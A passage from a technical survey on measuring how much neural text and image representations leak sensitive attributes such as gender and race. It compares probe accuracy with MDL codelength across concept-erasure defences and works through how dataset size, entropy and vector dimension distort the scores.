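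On the tweets, a standard probe correctly predicted the label for 80% of INLP's test vectors. An attacker could do the same despite the high MDL, whichever explanation is right. The evidence therefore better supports FEDERATE for defending against such an attacker.

### Both scores from one probe

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, avoid the problem of different training data. To compute the online code, they train probes with two hidden layers of 512 units on growing fractions of the training set, from 2% to 100%. They measure leakage as the test accuracy of the last probe, which is trained on the full set.

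Their own defence, IGBP, extends INLP to nonlinear classifiers. It trains a neural network to predict the attribute, then moves each vector to a point where the network's output should be close to 50%. It repeats this with new networks until one does little better than the base rate or performance on the main task begins to drop. They compared IGBP with INLP and two other erasure methods, RLACE (linear) and KCE (nonlinear). The table gives leakage in percent and then compression, and lower is better for both.

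| Defence | Biographies, BERT | Biographies, RoBERTa | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32 / 30.81 | 97.25 / 11.09 | 75.67 / 2.14 |
| INLP | 95.77 / 7.76 | 81.29 / 1.78 | 62.28 / 1.63 |
| RLACE | 98.55 / 13.31 | 90.87 / 2.80 | 61.92 / 1.62 |
| KCE | 97.35 / 11.67 | 96.60 / 6.57 | 73.63 / 2.12 |
| IGBP | 69.72 / 1.66 | 65.71 / 1.54 | 56.53 / 1.43 |

The two scores rank the five rows in the same order in every column. When the researchers repeated the biography experiment with fine-tuned encoders, the rankings differed only between methods whose accuracies were within about half a point of each other. These results fit the idea that different data caused some of the earlier disagreement, though the experiments also used other encoders and another probe.

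The scores still give different impressions of how much a defence achieved. On BERT's vectors, INLP cut compression from 30.81 to 7.76, while the probe's accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 95.8%. The probe's error rate rose sixfold, so the vectors did change considerably, but an attacker could still infer gender almost as well as before.

A separate test on word vectors confirms that INLP mostly removes linear information. After INLP, a linear classifier separated male-associated words from female-associated ones with only 55.0% accuracy, but a classifier with a curved boundary reached 94.4%. IGBP reduced the curved-boundary classifier's accuracy to 69.9%.

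Some of the compression values look too high for the accuracies reported with them. On the tweets, a compression of 1.43 means an average of 0.70 bits per label. But a probe that is wrong 43.5% of the time has an expected loss of at least 0.87 bits, twice its error rate, if its probabilities are accurate. The calculation may have mixed units. If the online code used natural logarithms and the uniform code used bits, a vector with no information about the attribute would have a compression of 1 / 0.693, or 1.44. Or the attribute may have been easier to predict in the training data than in the test data. Either way, a compression of about 1.5 in these results may indicate much less leakage than it seems to.

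### Encoders without a defence

The scores also agree when researchers compare ordinary encoders. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how well language models represent the gender and age of people who write reviews and social media posts. They trained two-layer probes on several versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa and found the same general trends in F1 and MDL.

How much a vector revealed depended heavily on the kind of writing. With RoBERTa-large, the probe predicted the writer's gender with an F1 of 80.7 for Facebook posts by public figures, but an average F1 of only 57.3 for posts by members of Congress. The researchers suggest that people reveal less about themselves in formal writing. A leakage score from one kind of text may therefore be a poor estimate for another, even with the same encoder.

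The encoders revealed more when trained on more data. Among RoBERTa-style models trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words, the average F1 across all tasks, including a grammar test, rose by 8.6 points between 1 billion and 30 billion words. But a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it represented gender and age. DeBERTa's newer versions judged grammar better than RoBERTa did, yet represented those two attributes no better.

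Lauscher and colleagues consider knowledge of sensitive attributes useful for understanding language, but someone trying to protect those attributes would count the same scores as leakage. Fine-tuning on other tasks tended to reduce this knowledge in the last layers, much as fine-tuning to predict occupations made gender harder to extract from representations of the biographies.

### Does extractable gender predict biased behaviour?

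In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) examined whether compression correlates with a model's behavior. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using either the original training data or data altered to reduce bias, with ten random seeds for each version. They then used a linear probe to measure how well gender labels could be compressed using the model's vectors.

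For each occupation, they also measured how much more often the model correctly identified the job for women than for men. They then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means the model does better on people who fit the stereotype, such as female nurses.

Finally, they froze each encoder and retrained only the last layer on the original data. If the encoder had lost its information about gender, the bias should not return.

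| Training data | Compression | Correlation with stereotype | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Extra copies, to balance each occupation | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Fewer examples, to balance each occupation | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Balancing each occupation by removing examples cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, which made it look like the most effective treatment, but compression barely changed. Retraining the last layer brought back most of the bias, because the encoder still contained the information and only the last layer had stopped using it. The small change in compression was a sign of this before the retraining.

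In a more direct test, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and trained only a last layer on RoBERTa's original vectors, which had a compression of 10.12. The correlation was 0.84 when they used the original data and 0.16 when they used fewer examples. The vectors were identical in both cases, so leakage alone could not have determined how biased the decisions were.

Across all the fine-tuned models, compression explained 5% of the variation in this correlation before retraining (R² = 0.046) and 30% afterwards. In the ten-seed experiment with another model, DeBERTa, the figures were 2% and 12%. For other measures of bias, R² ranged from almost zero to 0.57.

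The link was much stronger in a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Compression explained 82% of the variation in how much better the models did on stereotypical sentences than on sentences that contradict a stereotype. But most of that comes from the difference between two groups of models. The models trained on extra sentences with the genders swapped had compressions of about 1.5 and small performance gaps, and the others had compressions of about 2 and large gaps. The probe in this task predicted the stereotypical gender of a profession, such as "nurse", which is not a private fact about anyone.

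Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression is a better indicator of bias than CEAT, a test of how closely a model associates male and female names with words about careers and families. Their results support measuring how easily gender can be extracted, but they did not compare compression with a probe's accuracy, so it remains unclear whether codelength is the better measure of the two.

### What newer studies report

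Some researchers still use MDL. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measured the compression of gender labels at each layer of several encoders, using the Bias in Bios dataset. In all of them, the gender signal weakened through most of the layers, fell below that of an untrained network, and then rose to its highest level in the final layer. This is bad for privacy because systems often store or share the final layer's output. The paper's formula for compression divides the online codelength by the uniform codelength, but its discussion treats higher values as more leakage, which fits the inverse ratio.

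They also found that methods for reducing bias sometimes increased the gender information in the vectors while making the model's outputs less biased. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' experiment, where compression doubled with the extra copies.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, define nonlinear erasure as making it impossible for a nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network, to recover the attribute. That definition depends on whether a probe succeeds, not on how much effort it needs. Their defence, LEOPARD, learns a projection that makes the distributions of vectors for different groups, such as women and men, as similar as possible. The number of dimensions it keeps controls the trade-off between removing the attribute and preserving other information, and no single number is best in every case.

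Many of the latest studies report accuracy or a closely related measure. Öztürk and colleagues and Bajar and colleagues use balanced accuracy, He and colleagues use AUROC, and Liu and colleagues use the distance from chance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) plots a new classifier's accuracy on the sensitive attribute against accuracy on the main task. With GPT-2's vectors for the biographies, its method keeps occupation accuracy at about 70% when gender accuracy falls to about 58%. An earlier method, Obliviator, keeps occupation accuracy between 56% and 65% at the same level of leakage. Such a plot shows how useful the vectors remain, but not how many labels the attacker needed.

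*SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires no classifier. It looks for a single direction in the vector space along which the vectors' positions correlate with the attribute, and calls the strength of that correlation "structured leakage". Someone who only sorts or plots the vectors could then see an attribute such as age. But a low value is weak evidence of privacy, because a probe can combine several directions or use a curved boundary, as the INLP results show.

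## Why does the score change with the dataset?

In the comparison of FEDERATE with other defences, MDL ranged from 13.50 to 257.94, mostly because of differences between the datasets rather than the defences. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that MDL depends on the dataset and on the number of coordinates in the vector, so scores from different datasets can't be compared. Accuracy also changes with the dataset, but this is easier to miss because accuracy always lies between 0 and 100%.

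### Longer lists take more bits

A codelength is a sum over labels, so more labels usually mean a longer code. Maheshwari and colleagues report the MDL of a baseline that guesses at random and describe it as the upper bound for each dataset.

| Dataset | Records | MDL, random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 20.15 |
| Tweets | 200,000 | 31.30 |
| CelebA | Over 200,000 | 104.64 |
| Biographies | 393,423 | 265.44 |

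An encoder that leaked no information about sex on Adult would score about 20. On CelebA, the encoder with adversarial training scored 46.61. Comparing these scores directly would make the CelebA encoder look more than twice as private, even though a probe could predict sex from its vectors with 87% accuracy.

The ceilings rise with the number of records, but not in proportion. The tweets and CelebA have about the same number of records, yet one ceiling is more than three times the other. Encoding a balanced attribute with two values takes at least 1 bit per label when no information about the attribute is available. If the unit is a thousand bits, a ceiling of 31.3 is enough to encode the labels of only about 31,300 tweets, far fewer than 200,000.

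The ceiling for the biographies fits one bit per training label, but this reading fails elsewhere. On Adult, it gives 0.69 bits per training record, which is too low. Even if two thirds of the people are men, the entropy of sex is 0.92 bits, and random guessing can't average less than that. So the number of labels encoded, or the unit, is probably not what the biographies suggest. Each ceiling is still useful within its own dataset.

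Whitney and colleagues show that the growth has no limit unless the vector fully determines the attribute. The expected codelength is

L = Σ L(i) ≥ n H(Z | R)

because no probe, however well trained, can have an expected loss below H(Z | R). Suppose this remaining uncertainty is 0.3 bits per person, and that the probe's early mistakes add 2,000 bits in total before it has learned all it can.

| Labels | Cost of learning | Remaining uncertainty | Codelength | Share due to learning |
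|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 bits | 40% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 bits | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 300,000 | 302,000 bits | 0.7% |

The vectors reveal the attribute equally in every row. But as the dataset grows, the effort of learning, which MDL was chosen to measure, becomes a negligible part of the score. With a million labels, the codelength provides little information beyond the probe's final loss.

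Total codelengths can be misleading when datasets differ in size. In Voita and Titov's linguistic experiments with layer 1 of ELMo, the online code took 192 kbits for parts of speech and 8.8 kbits for the relation between two marked words, such as a tool and its user. Parts of speech were much easier to predict, with an accuracy of 97.8% compared with 75.2%, but their code was longer because it covered 2.07 million labels instead of 6,851. Per label, parts of speech took 0.09 bits and relations took 1.28.

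### How much there is to find out

Two datasets of the same size can also have different ceilings, because the entropy of the attribute depends on how many values it has and how common each one is. For 10,000 people and a vector that reveals nothing, a code that knows only the proportions would have these lengths:

| Attribute | Entropy per person | Codelength |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, 50% and 50% | 1.00 bits | 10,000 bits |
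| Two values, 67% and 33% | 0.91 bits | 9,150 bits |
| Two values, 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 4,690 bits |
| Two values, 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 810 bits |
| Five equally common values | 2.32 bits | 23,220 bits |

If a vector removed half the uncertainty about the five-valued attribute, the codelength would still be at least 11,610 bits. That is longer than the codelength for a balanced two-valued attribute about which the vector contains no information.

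This entropy depends partly on how researchers draw their sample. In the hospital notes that Liu and colleagues studied, 71.65% of the records belonged to White patients. No matter how the other records are divided among the remaining four groups, the entropy of race can't exceed 1.43 bits per record. When the researchers drew equal numbers from all five groups, the entropy was 2.32 bits. Balancing the sample therefore raised the ceiling per record by more than 60%, without any change to the encoder.

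### Obvious cues

Some texts state the attribute almost outright, as biographies do when they contain pronouns. Imagine that a pronoun reveals the writer's gender in some biographies and that the others contain no clue at all. With equal numbers of men and women, a fully trained probe would get these results:

| Biographies with a pronoun | Accuracy | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.8 bits |
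| 50% | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| 90% | 95% | 0.1 bits |

The encoder treats a pronoun the same way in all three cases, and only the texts differ. The averages also hide how much the risk varies between people. Everyone whose biography has a pronoun is completely exposed, even when an accuracy of 60% makes the leak look mild.

Cues to an attribute in the text can affect code length more than the number of labels does. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that pretrained BERT's vectors gave a far shorter code for gender in the biographies than for race in the tweets, although there are more biographies than tweets. Removing the cues lengthens the code, as Orgad and colleagues found when they deleted names and gendered words.

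A correlation between the attribute and the encoder's main task can act as a cue as well. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) introduces a defence called FaRM, which pushes apart the vectors of people who share an attribute value while keeping the whole set compact, so that the groups overlap. The researchers tested it on tweets with different mixes of dialect and sentiment. The 80% mix had the same skew as Maheshwari and colleagues' training tweets, while in the 50% mix dialect and sentiment were unrelated. A probe then predicted race with the following accuracy:

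| Defence | 50% mix | 60% mix | 70% mix | 80% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 87.8% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| INLP | 69.5% | 82.2% | 80.3% | 69.9% |
| FaRM | 54.2% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 52.1% |

The mix hardly affected the undefended encoder, but it changed INLP's leakage by almost 13 points and FaRM's by almost 18. Leakage did not rise steadily with the correlation, so the correlation can't be the whole explanation. The researchers trained the models separately for each mix, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, a developer who tested FaRM only on the 50% mix would have expected near-chance leakage but could have got 70% on slightly different data.

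### Where on the curve?

A probe's accuracy depends on how many labels it was trained on, although it isn't a sum over those labels as MDL is. Whitney and colleagues call the graph of loss against the number of training labels the loss-data curve. Testing one trained probe gives the height of this curve at a single point, while MDL is the area under the curve up to that point.

Published accuracies often come from probes trained on different amounts of data. Maheshwari and colleagues' leakage probe had about 9,800 training examples for Adult and over 40,000 for CelebA. Even if sex were equally hard to learn from both sets of vectors, the CelebA probe would have an advantage.

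The dataset's size can change which vector appears to leak more, because additional labels don't improve every probe equally. One vector may reveal a little to an attacker with few labels and not much more after that, while another reveals nothing until the attacker has many labels and then reveals a lot. The ranking by final loss changes where their loss curves cross. The ranking by MDL changes at a larger dataset size, because MDL measures the area under the curve, which includes the earlier losses. Between those two sizes, final loss and MDL rank the vectors differently, even when researchers compute both from the same probes and data.

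### A noisy label and a string of bits

Whitney and colleagues construct an example in which the curves cross sharply. Each person has a string *x* of *d* random bits. The attribute is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The attacker doesn't know which bits determine the attribute.

One encoder outputs the attribute but flips it with probability α. The attacker's best strategy is to predict whatever the encoder outputs, which gives an accuracy of 1 − α however many labels the attacker has. The other encoder outputs the whole string, so each labelled person gives the attacker one equation about which bits determine the attribute. With *d* independent equations, the attacker can solve them and predict everyone's attribute perfectly.

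When *d* = 100 and α = 0.1, each person's label takes h(0.1) = 0.469 bits to encode with the noisy label, assuming the probe knows the error rate. With the string, a label takes 1 bit if its equation is independent of the earlier ones and 0 bits if it follows from them. At most 100 equations can be independent, so the code never exceeds 100 bits.

| Labels | Accuracy, noisy label | Accuracy, string | Codelength, noisy label | Codelength, string |
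|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 50% | 23 bits | 50 bits |
| 150 | 90% | 100% | 70 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100% | 469 bits | 100 bits |
| 10,000 | 90% | 100% | 4,690 bits | 100 bits |

By both scores, the string is the safer vector with 50 labels and the more dangerous one with 1,000. With 150, an attacker can predict everyone's attribute from the string, but its codelength is still longer than the other vector's, so a defender who relied on MDL would choose to release it. The ranking by MDL reverses at about 213 labels.

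The example assumes an attacker who knows how to solve the equations. An ordinary neural network would probably not find the pattern in 100 bits, so both scores would make the string look safe at any of these sizes.

### Flips in real data

Rankings also changed in Whitney and colleagues' two experiments on real data. In one, probes had to identify MNIST digits from one of three representations of each image: the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photos, the raw pixels, or the eight numbers produced by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild the digits. Losses and codelengths are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

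| Representation | Loss, 60 labels | Codelength, 60 labels | Loss, 31,936 labels | Codelength, 31,936 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.88 | 122.8 | 0.05 | 2,165 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 147.3 | 0.10 | 5,002 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 93.8 | 0.13 | 4,898 |

If the digit were a sensitive attribute, the autoencoder would leak the most after 60 labels by either score. After 31,936 labels, it has the highest loss and so leaks the least by that score, but the raw pixels still look slightly safer by codelength. The scores are expected to disagree like this when the two loss curves have crossed but the areas under them, which determine codelength, have not yet changed order.

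The other experiment used the part-of-speech labels and the three ELMo layers from Voita and Titov's work.

| ELMo layer | Loss, 461 labels | Codelength, 461 labels | Loss, 474,838 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838, so a defender choosing which layer to share would reject it based on the smaller dataset but prefer it based on the larger one. Each point is an average of eight runs on the MNIST curves and four on the ELMo curves, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger reversals.

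Voita and Titov found that codelength ranked layers 1 and 2 consistently across random seeds. Every seed used the same dataset, so this result doesn't show whether the ranking holds when the number of labels, *n*, changes. Whitney and colleagues propose measuring the extra codelength needed to reach a chosen loss instead, which stops depending on *n* once the dataset is large enough.

The score's dependence on *n*, the number of labels, can still be useful to a defender, though. An attacker with 461 labels would learn more from layer 0 than from layer 2, while an attacker with 474,838 would learn less from layer 0. Each ranking of the layers is right for an attacker with that many labels, so it should be reported with the number of labels used.

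### How many labels a comparison needs

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that datasets for probing language models range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000, and offers a way to estimate how many a comparison needs. Researchers first run a small pilot to measure the gap in accuracy between two probes. They then collect enough training data that each probe's accuracy is very likely to be within half that gap of the best accuracy that type of probe could reach. If both accuracies are that close to their limits, more data can't reverse the probes' order.

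The estimate uses a standard bound from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in accuracy is at most

√(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n)

where *n* is the number of training examples and |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce. For a logistic regression on vectors of 4,096 numbers and δ = 10⁻⁸, Zhu and colleagues calculate that a shortfall of at most 5 points requires about 40,000 examples. That would be enough to compare probes whose accuracies are 10 points apart. For probes 5 points apart, the same formula requires four times as many.

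However, Zhu and colleagues miscount the possible probes in this calculation. The probe has 4,097 weights, and each is a 32-bit number that can take 2³² values. They multiply 2³² by 4,097, but the weights vary independently, so the correct number is 2³² raised to the power 4,097. With that number, the bound requires about 73 million examples instead of 40,000. The recommended sizes therefore don't guarantee that a ranking will stay the same with more data.

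The recommended dataset sizes may still be useful as a rule of thumb. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on probes for properties such as a sentence's tense, and the recommended sizes always gave a statistical power above 0.8, so a repeated test would detect the difference between the two probes more than 80% of the time. But a defender facing a better-equipped attacker would need to know whether the difference would keep the same sign with ten times as much data, and statistical power doesn't measure that.

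They also derive a bound for the online code, but it is looser by a factor proportional to n / t₁, where n is the size of the dataset and t₁ is the size of the first block. The first block is usually 0.1% of the data, so n / t₁ is 1,000. The bound therefore gives little assurance that a small difference in MDL would persist on a different dataset.

### Overfitting in the early blocks

Overfitted probes in the early blocks can make an online code longer than the uniform code. In the MNIST experiment, identifying 60 digits with the uniform code would take 60 × ln 10 = 138.2 nats, but the online code based on raw pixels took 147.3. The pixels clearly contain information about the digit, and after training on 60 labels, the probe had a loss of 1.54 nats per digit, well below the uniform code's 2.30. But the earlier probes had made confident mistakes, which lengthened the code by more than the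 later probes shortened it.

If a vector reveals nothing about the attribute, its labels can take more bits to encode than under the uniform code, because the later probes save no bits to offset any that the earlier ones waste. For example, a probe that guesses a balanced binary attribute at chance but assigns 90% probability to each guess needs an average of 1.74 bits per label instead of 1. The random baseline is therefore not a strict upper bound on MDL, and a badly overfitted probe that exceeds it would make the representation look more private than it is.

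The size of this effect depends on the dataset because the blocks usually end at set percentages of the data. With 1,000 labels, the first probe trains on one person and the next ones on two, four and eight. With the 256,000 training biographies, the first probe trains on 256 examples. For 10,000 examples, the schedule that Sun and colleagues use would make about 900 small updates to one probe instead of training ten separate probes. Two researchers could therefore report different "online code" lengths for the same vectors.

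### A check on published scores

Dividing a published MDL by the number of training labels is a quick way to spot such problems. The table gives this ratio for results from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' scrubber and from FaRM. In each case, the attribute has two balanced values and the probe did little or no better than chance, so a code that ignored the vectors would take about 1 bit per label. MDL is given in thousands, apparently of bits.

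| Defence and data | Training labels | MDL | MDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber, small dataset | 3,500 | 6.9 | 1.97 |
| Scrubber, medium dataset | 38,000 | 74.7 | 1.97 |
| Scrubber, age on PAN16 | 160,000 | 315.1 | 1.97 |
| FaRM, gender on PAN16 | 160,000 | 312.4 | 1.95 |
| FaRM, age on PAN16 | 160,000 | 312.6 | 1.95 |

All five codes are almost twice as long as the uniform code. Overfitting could make a code this long, but it should add more bits per label when the probes have fewer examples. Instead, the ratio is nearly the same for 3,500 labels as for 160,000. A constant factor in the calculation would fit that pattern better, although we can't identify one from the arithmetic.

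Such a factor would multiply every score equally, so it would not affect the ranking of defences on one dataset. It would, however, affect any compression values calculated from the scores. The results above would give a compression of about 0.5, as if Alice needed twice as many bits with the vectors as without them.

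## Why does the score change with the size of the representation?

Increasing a vector's dimension, meaning how many numbers it contains, gives the probe more weights to learn, which lengthens the code. It may also make the attribute easier to learn, which shortens the code. The net effect depends on how many labels there are and how strongly the researchers regularize the probe. Maheshwari and colleagues don't explain why MDL depends on the dimension.

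### What each weight costs

Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, has one weight for each number in the vector and one constant, called the bias. For a model with *k* such adjustable values, a classical approximation of the codelength is

L ≈ n H(Z | R) + (k / 2) log₂ n

The first term is the remaining uncertainty if the probe can represent the true probabilities. The second is the extra code length needed to learn the weights, and it is the same approximation that Ray Choudhury and Kalra cite. Rissanen proved that for almost every set of true weights, no code has an expected length much below the sum of these terms when *n* is large. *Codage arithmetique pour la description d'une distribution* (2007) sets out this result.

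The factor of one half arises because *n* labels determine a weight only to within about 1/√n. Alice therefore has to distinguish about √n values, which takes ½ log₂ n bits, or 6.6 bits per weight for 10,000 labels. In the online code she sends no weights, but inaccurate weights add a little to the loss on every label, and the total added loss is about the same number of bits.

Suppose that 10,000 people have a balanced attribute and that 0.3 bits of uncertainty per person remain at every vector size. The formula then gives:

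| Numbers in the vector | Labels per weight | Cost of learning | Codelength | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 154 | 430 bits | 3,430 bits | 2.9 |
| 256 | 39 | 1,710 bits | 4,710 bits | 2.1 |
| 768 | 13 | 5,100 bits | 8,100 bits | 1.2 |
| 4,096 | 2.4 | 27,200 bits | 30,200 bits | 0.33 |

Every vector in the table reveals the same amount about the attribute, yet replacing the 64-number vector with the 768-number one would more than double the MDL.

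The last row can't be right, because the uniform code needs only 10,000 bits, and Alice could use it and tell Bob so with one more bit. The formula describes what happens when *k* stays fixed and *n* grows. Grünwald and Roos give the conditions under which it holds. The formula applies to logistic regression only if the best-fitting weights stay within a bounded region. It also omits a constant that doesn't depend on *n* but can be large for a large model. For the online code, the formula holds only on average.

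*Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016) studied a simpler model, which learns only the proportions of several categories, and found that a closely related approximation was very good once there were about 100 examples per category. If logistic regression needed about 100 labels per number in the vector, only the 64-number vector in the table would have enough, and the 768-number vector would need about 77,000. Computing the exact value is rarely possible. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) points out that for logistic regression this requires a sum over every possible labelling, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ labellings for 100 people.

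### When a probe can fit any labels

The formula fails for wide vectors because a linear probe with enough weights can fit any labels at all. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings a flat boundary can produce. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) gives the result, which for *n* vectors of *d* numbers is

C(n, d) = 2 Σ (n − 1 choose k)

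where *k* now runs from 0 to d − 1. The vectors must not be specially aligned, and the boundary passes through the origin. A bias lets the boundary move away from the origin and counts as one more dimension.

For example, four people with two-number vectors have 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. A probe with a bias has *d* = 3, so it can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of them. With a third number in each vector, it can produce all 16.

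In general, the probe can fit every labelling when *n* is at most *d*, and exactly half of them when *n* = 2*d*. When *d* is large, the fraction it can fit drops abruptly around *n* = 2*d*. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) expresses this as a capacity of 2*d*, the average number of random labels the probe can fit before it fails if they arrive one at a time.

A probe with a bias on a 4,096-number vector therefore has a capacity of about 8,200 labels. In an online code for 10,000 labels with the usual block ends, the largest training set has 5,000 labels. All ten probes could therefore fit their training labels perfectly, even if the labels were random. On a 768-number vector, eight of the ten probes could do so.

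*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports probes on 2,068 samples with vectors of 3,072 numbers. Because the vectors have more dimensions than there are samples, a linear probe could have fitted any labelling of them, so high training accuracy would not be evidence that the vectors encode an attribute. On held-out samples, linear probes reached 98.8% accuracy at identifying which of two gender-associated dialects a text used, but only 71.7% at identifying the gender of the name signed at the end.

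Held-out scores are informative but noisy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) gives the variance of a useless probe's AUROC as (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of test examples with and without the attribute. With 50 of each, the standard deviation is 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.55 is no evidence of a leak.

A wider vector also makes the probe itself less accurate when labels are scarce. Imagine that men's and women's vectors differ along a single direction, by two standard deviations, and that all other directions contain only noise. The best possible accuracy is 84.1% at any size. A probe that uses the difference between the two groups' average vectors would reach approximately:

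| Numbers in the vector | 1,000 training labels | 10,000 training labels |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| 768 | 77.4% | 83.2% |
| 4,096 | 67.1% | 80.0% |

A probe's accuracy, like its codelength, depends on the size of the representation, though the gap in accuracy between large and small representations closes as the probe gets more labels. An online codelength always includes the losses from the early blocks, where the gap is widest.

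### The penalty can decide the result

When a linear probe can separate the training labels perfectly, no finite weights minimize the training loss. Doubling weights that separate the labels pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and lowers the loss, so training without a penalty would increase the weights without limit. A wrong prediction made with probability near 1 in the next block could then add a very large number of bits to the codelength.

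*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) calculates when this happens for normally distributed vectors. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the vectors, separation becomes almost certain when *d*/*n* exceeds 0.5, which is Cover's threshold. The threshold is lower if the labels depend on the vectors or if one value is more common. For unrelated labels split 90 to 10, it is 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 examples at that split, best-fitting weights always existed when *d*/*n* was below 0.24 and never existed when it was above 0.28.

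With 4,096 numbers per vector and 10,000 labels, *d*/*n* is 0.41. At this ratio, if an attribute is unrelated to the vectors, best-fitting weights would exist when its labels are balanced but not when they are split 90 to 10. If a balanced attribute does leak, whether such weights exist depends on how strongly it leaks.

Researchers usually prevent infinite weights by penalising large ones, and the strength of the penalty then affects the codelength. Shamir (2020), in *Logistic Regression Regret*, lists a bound that shows how much. Suppose every number in the vector lies between −1 and 1, and *B* is the largest permitted length of the weight vector. A suitable learner then needs at most

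(d / 2) log₂(B² n / d + e)

bits more than the best fixed weights within that limit, where e is about 2.72. For 10,000 labels, this gives:

| Numbers in the vector | Limit *B* = 1 | Limit *B* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,530 bits | 3,970 bits |
| 4,096 | 4,850 bits | 16,280 bits |

For the wider vector, loosening the limit on the weights raises the bound on the number of bits needed for learning from about half the length of the uniform code to well above that length. These are upper bounds, and a tight limit may exclude the weights that predict the attribute best. Even so, a codelength from a wide vector and few labels is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the penalty.

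A vector can also be easier to learn from than its number of dimensions suggests. Hai and Li's upper bound on a linear probe's overfitting depends on the size of the probe's weights and how spread out the vectors are, but not on how many dimensions they have. Their lower bound on the extra error depends on the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. By that measure, 4,096-dimensional vectors that vary in only 50 independent directions resemble 50-dimensional ones.

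### How a wider vector can shorten the code

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the attribute is "yes" when they match. Logistic regression can't predict the attribute from these numbers, so 10,000 labels take about 10,000 bits to encode. If the encoder also outputs the product of the two numbers, logistic regression can predict the attribute perfectly with a single weight, and the code shrinks to a small fraction of that length. The product puts information already in the first two numbers into a form that a linear probe can use.

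In the images that Marty and colleagues used, a network needs few bits to learn to predict the label from colour. It needs many bits to learn to predict the label from a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns, because it has to memorise the patterns. An encoder that turned the watermark into one clear number would remove the need for most of those bits.

Experiments with untrained encoders come closest to isolating the effect of vector size. *No Training Required* (2019) varied three kinds of random sentence encoder from 512 to 24,576 dimensions and tested them on ten tasks. Scores mostly rose with size, and on some tasks were still rising at the largest size. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) trained word vectors of different sizes, averaged them over each sentence and found the same trend, with smaller gains at larger sizes.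 At equal size, two purpose-built sentence encoders had little or no advantage over these averages. Eger and colleagues conclude that tests based on logistic regression favour larger vectors.

Probe accuracy does not always rise with the size of the representation. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) tested whether a probe could detect if a sentence contained a given word. With one type of recurrent network, accuracy peaked when the representation had 750 numbers and then fell. With averaged word vectors, accuracy was exceptionally high at 100 and 300 numbers and lower at larger sizes.

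Comparisons of whole language models are harder to interpret, because larger models usually have wider vectors but also differ in depth and ability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) ran probes on 67 datasets for each of 25 models. The share of successful probes ranged from 13.4% for the 14-million-parameter Pythia to 94.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, and model size was the best predictor of success.

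The choice of probes can reverse which of two models scores higher. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) measured how well probes predict a writer's language proficiency. A 4-billion-parameter model had a higher average score across layers and probes than an 8-billion-parameter one. Excluding the linear regression probe, which did unusually badly, put the larger model ahead by 0.002.

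The broadest comparison for sensitive attributes is in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* by Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026). They ran eight datasets through 11 families of language models, most in several sizes, and trained a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer to predict which identity groups each text involved. They scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

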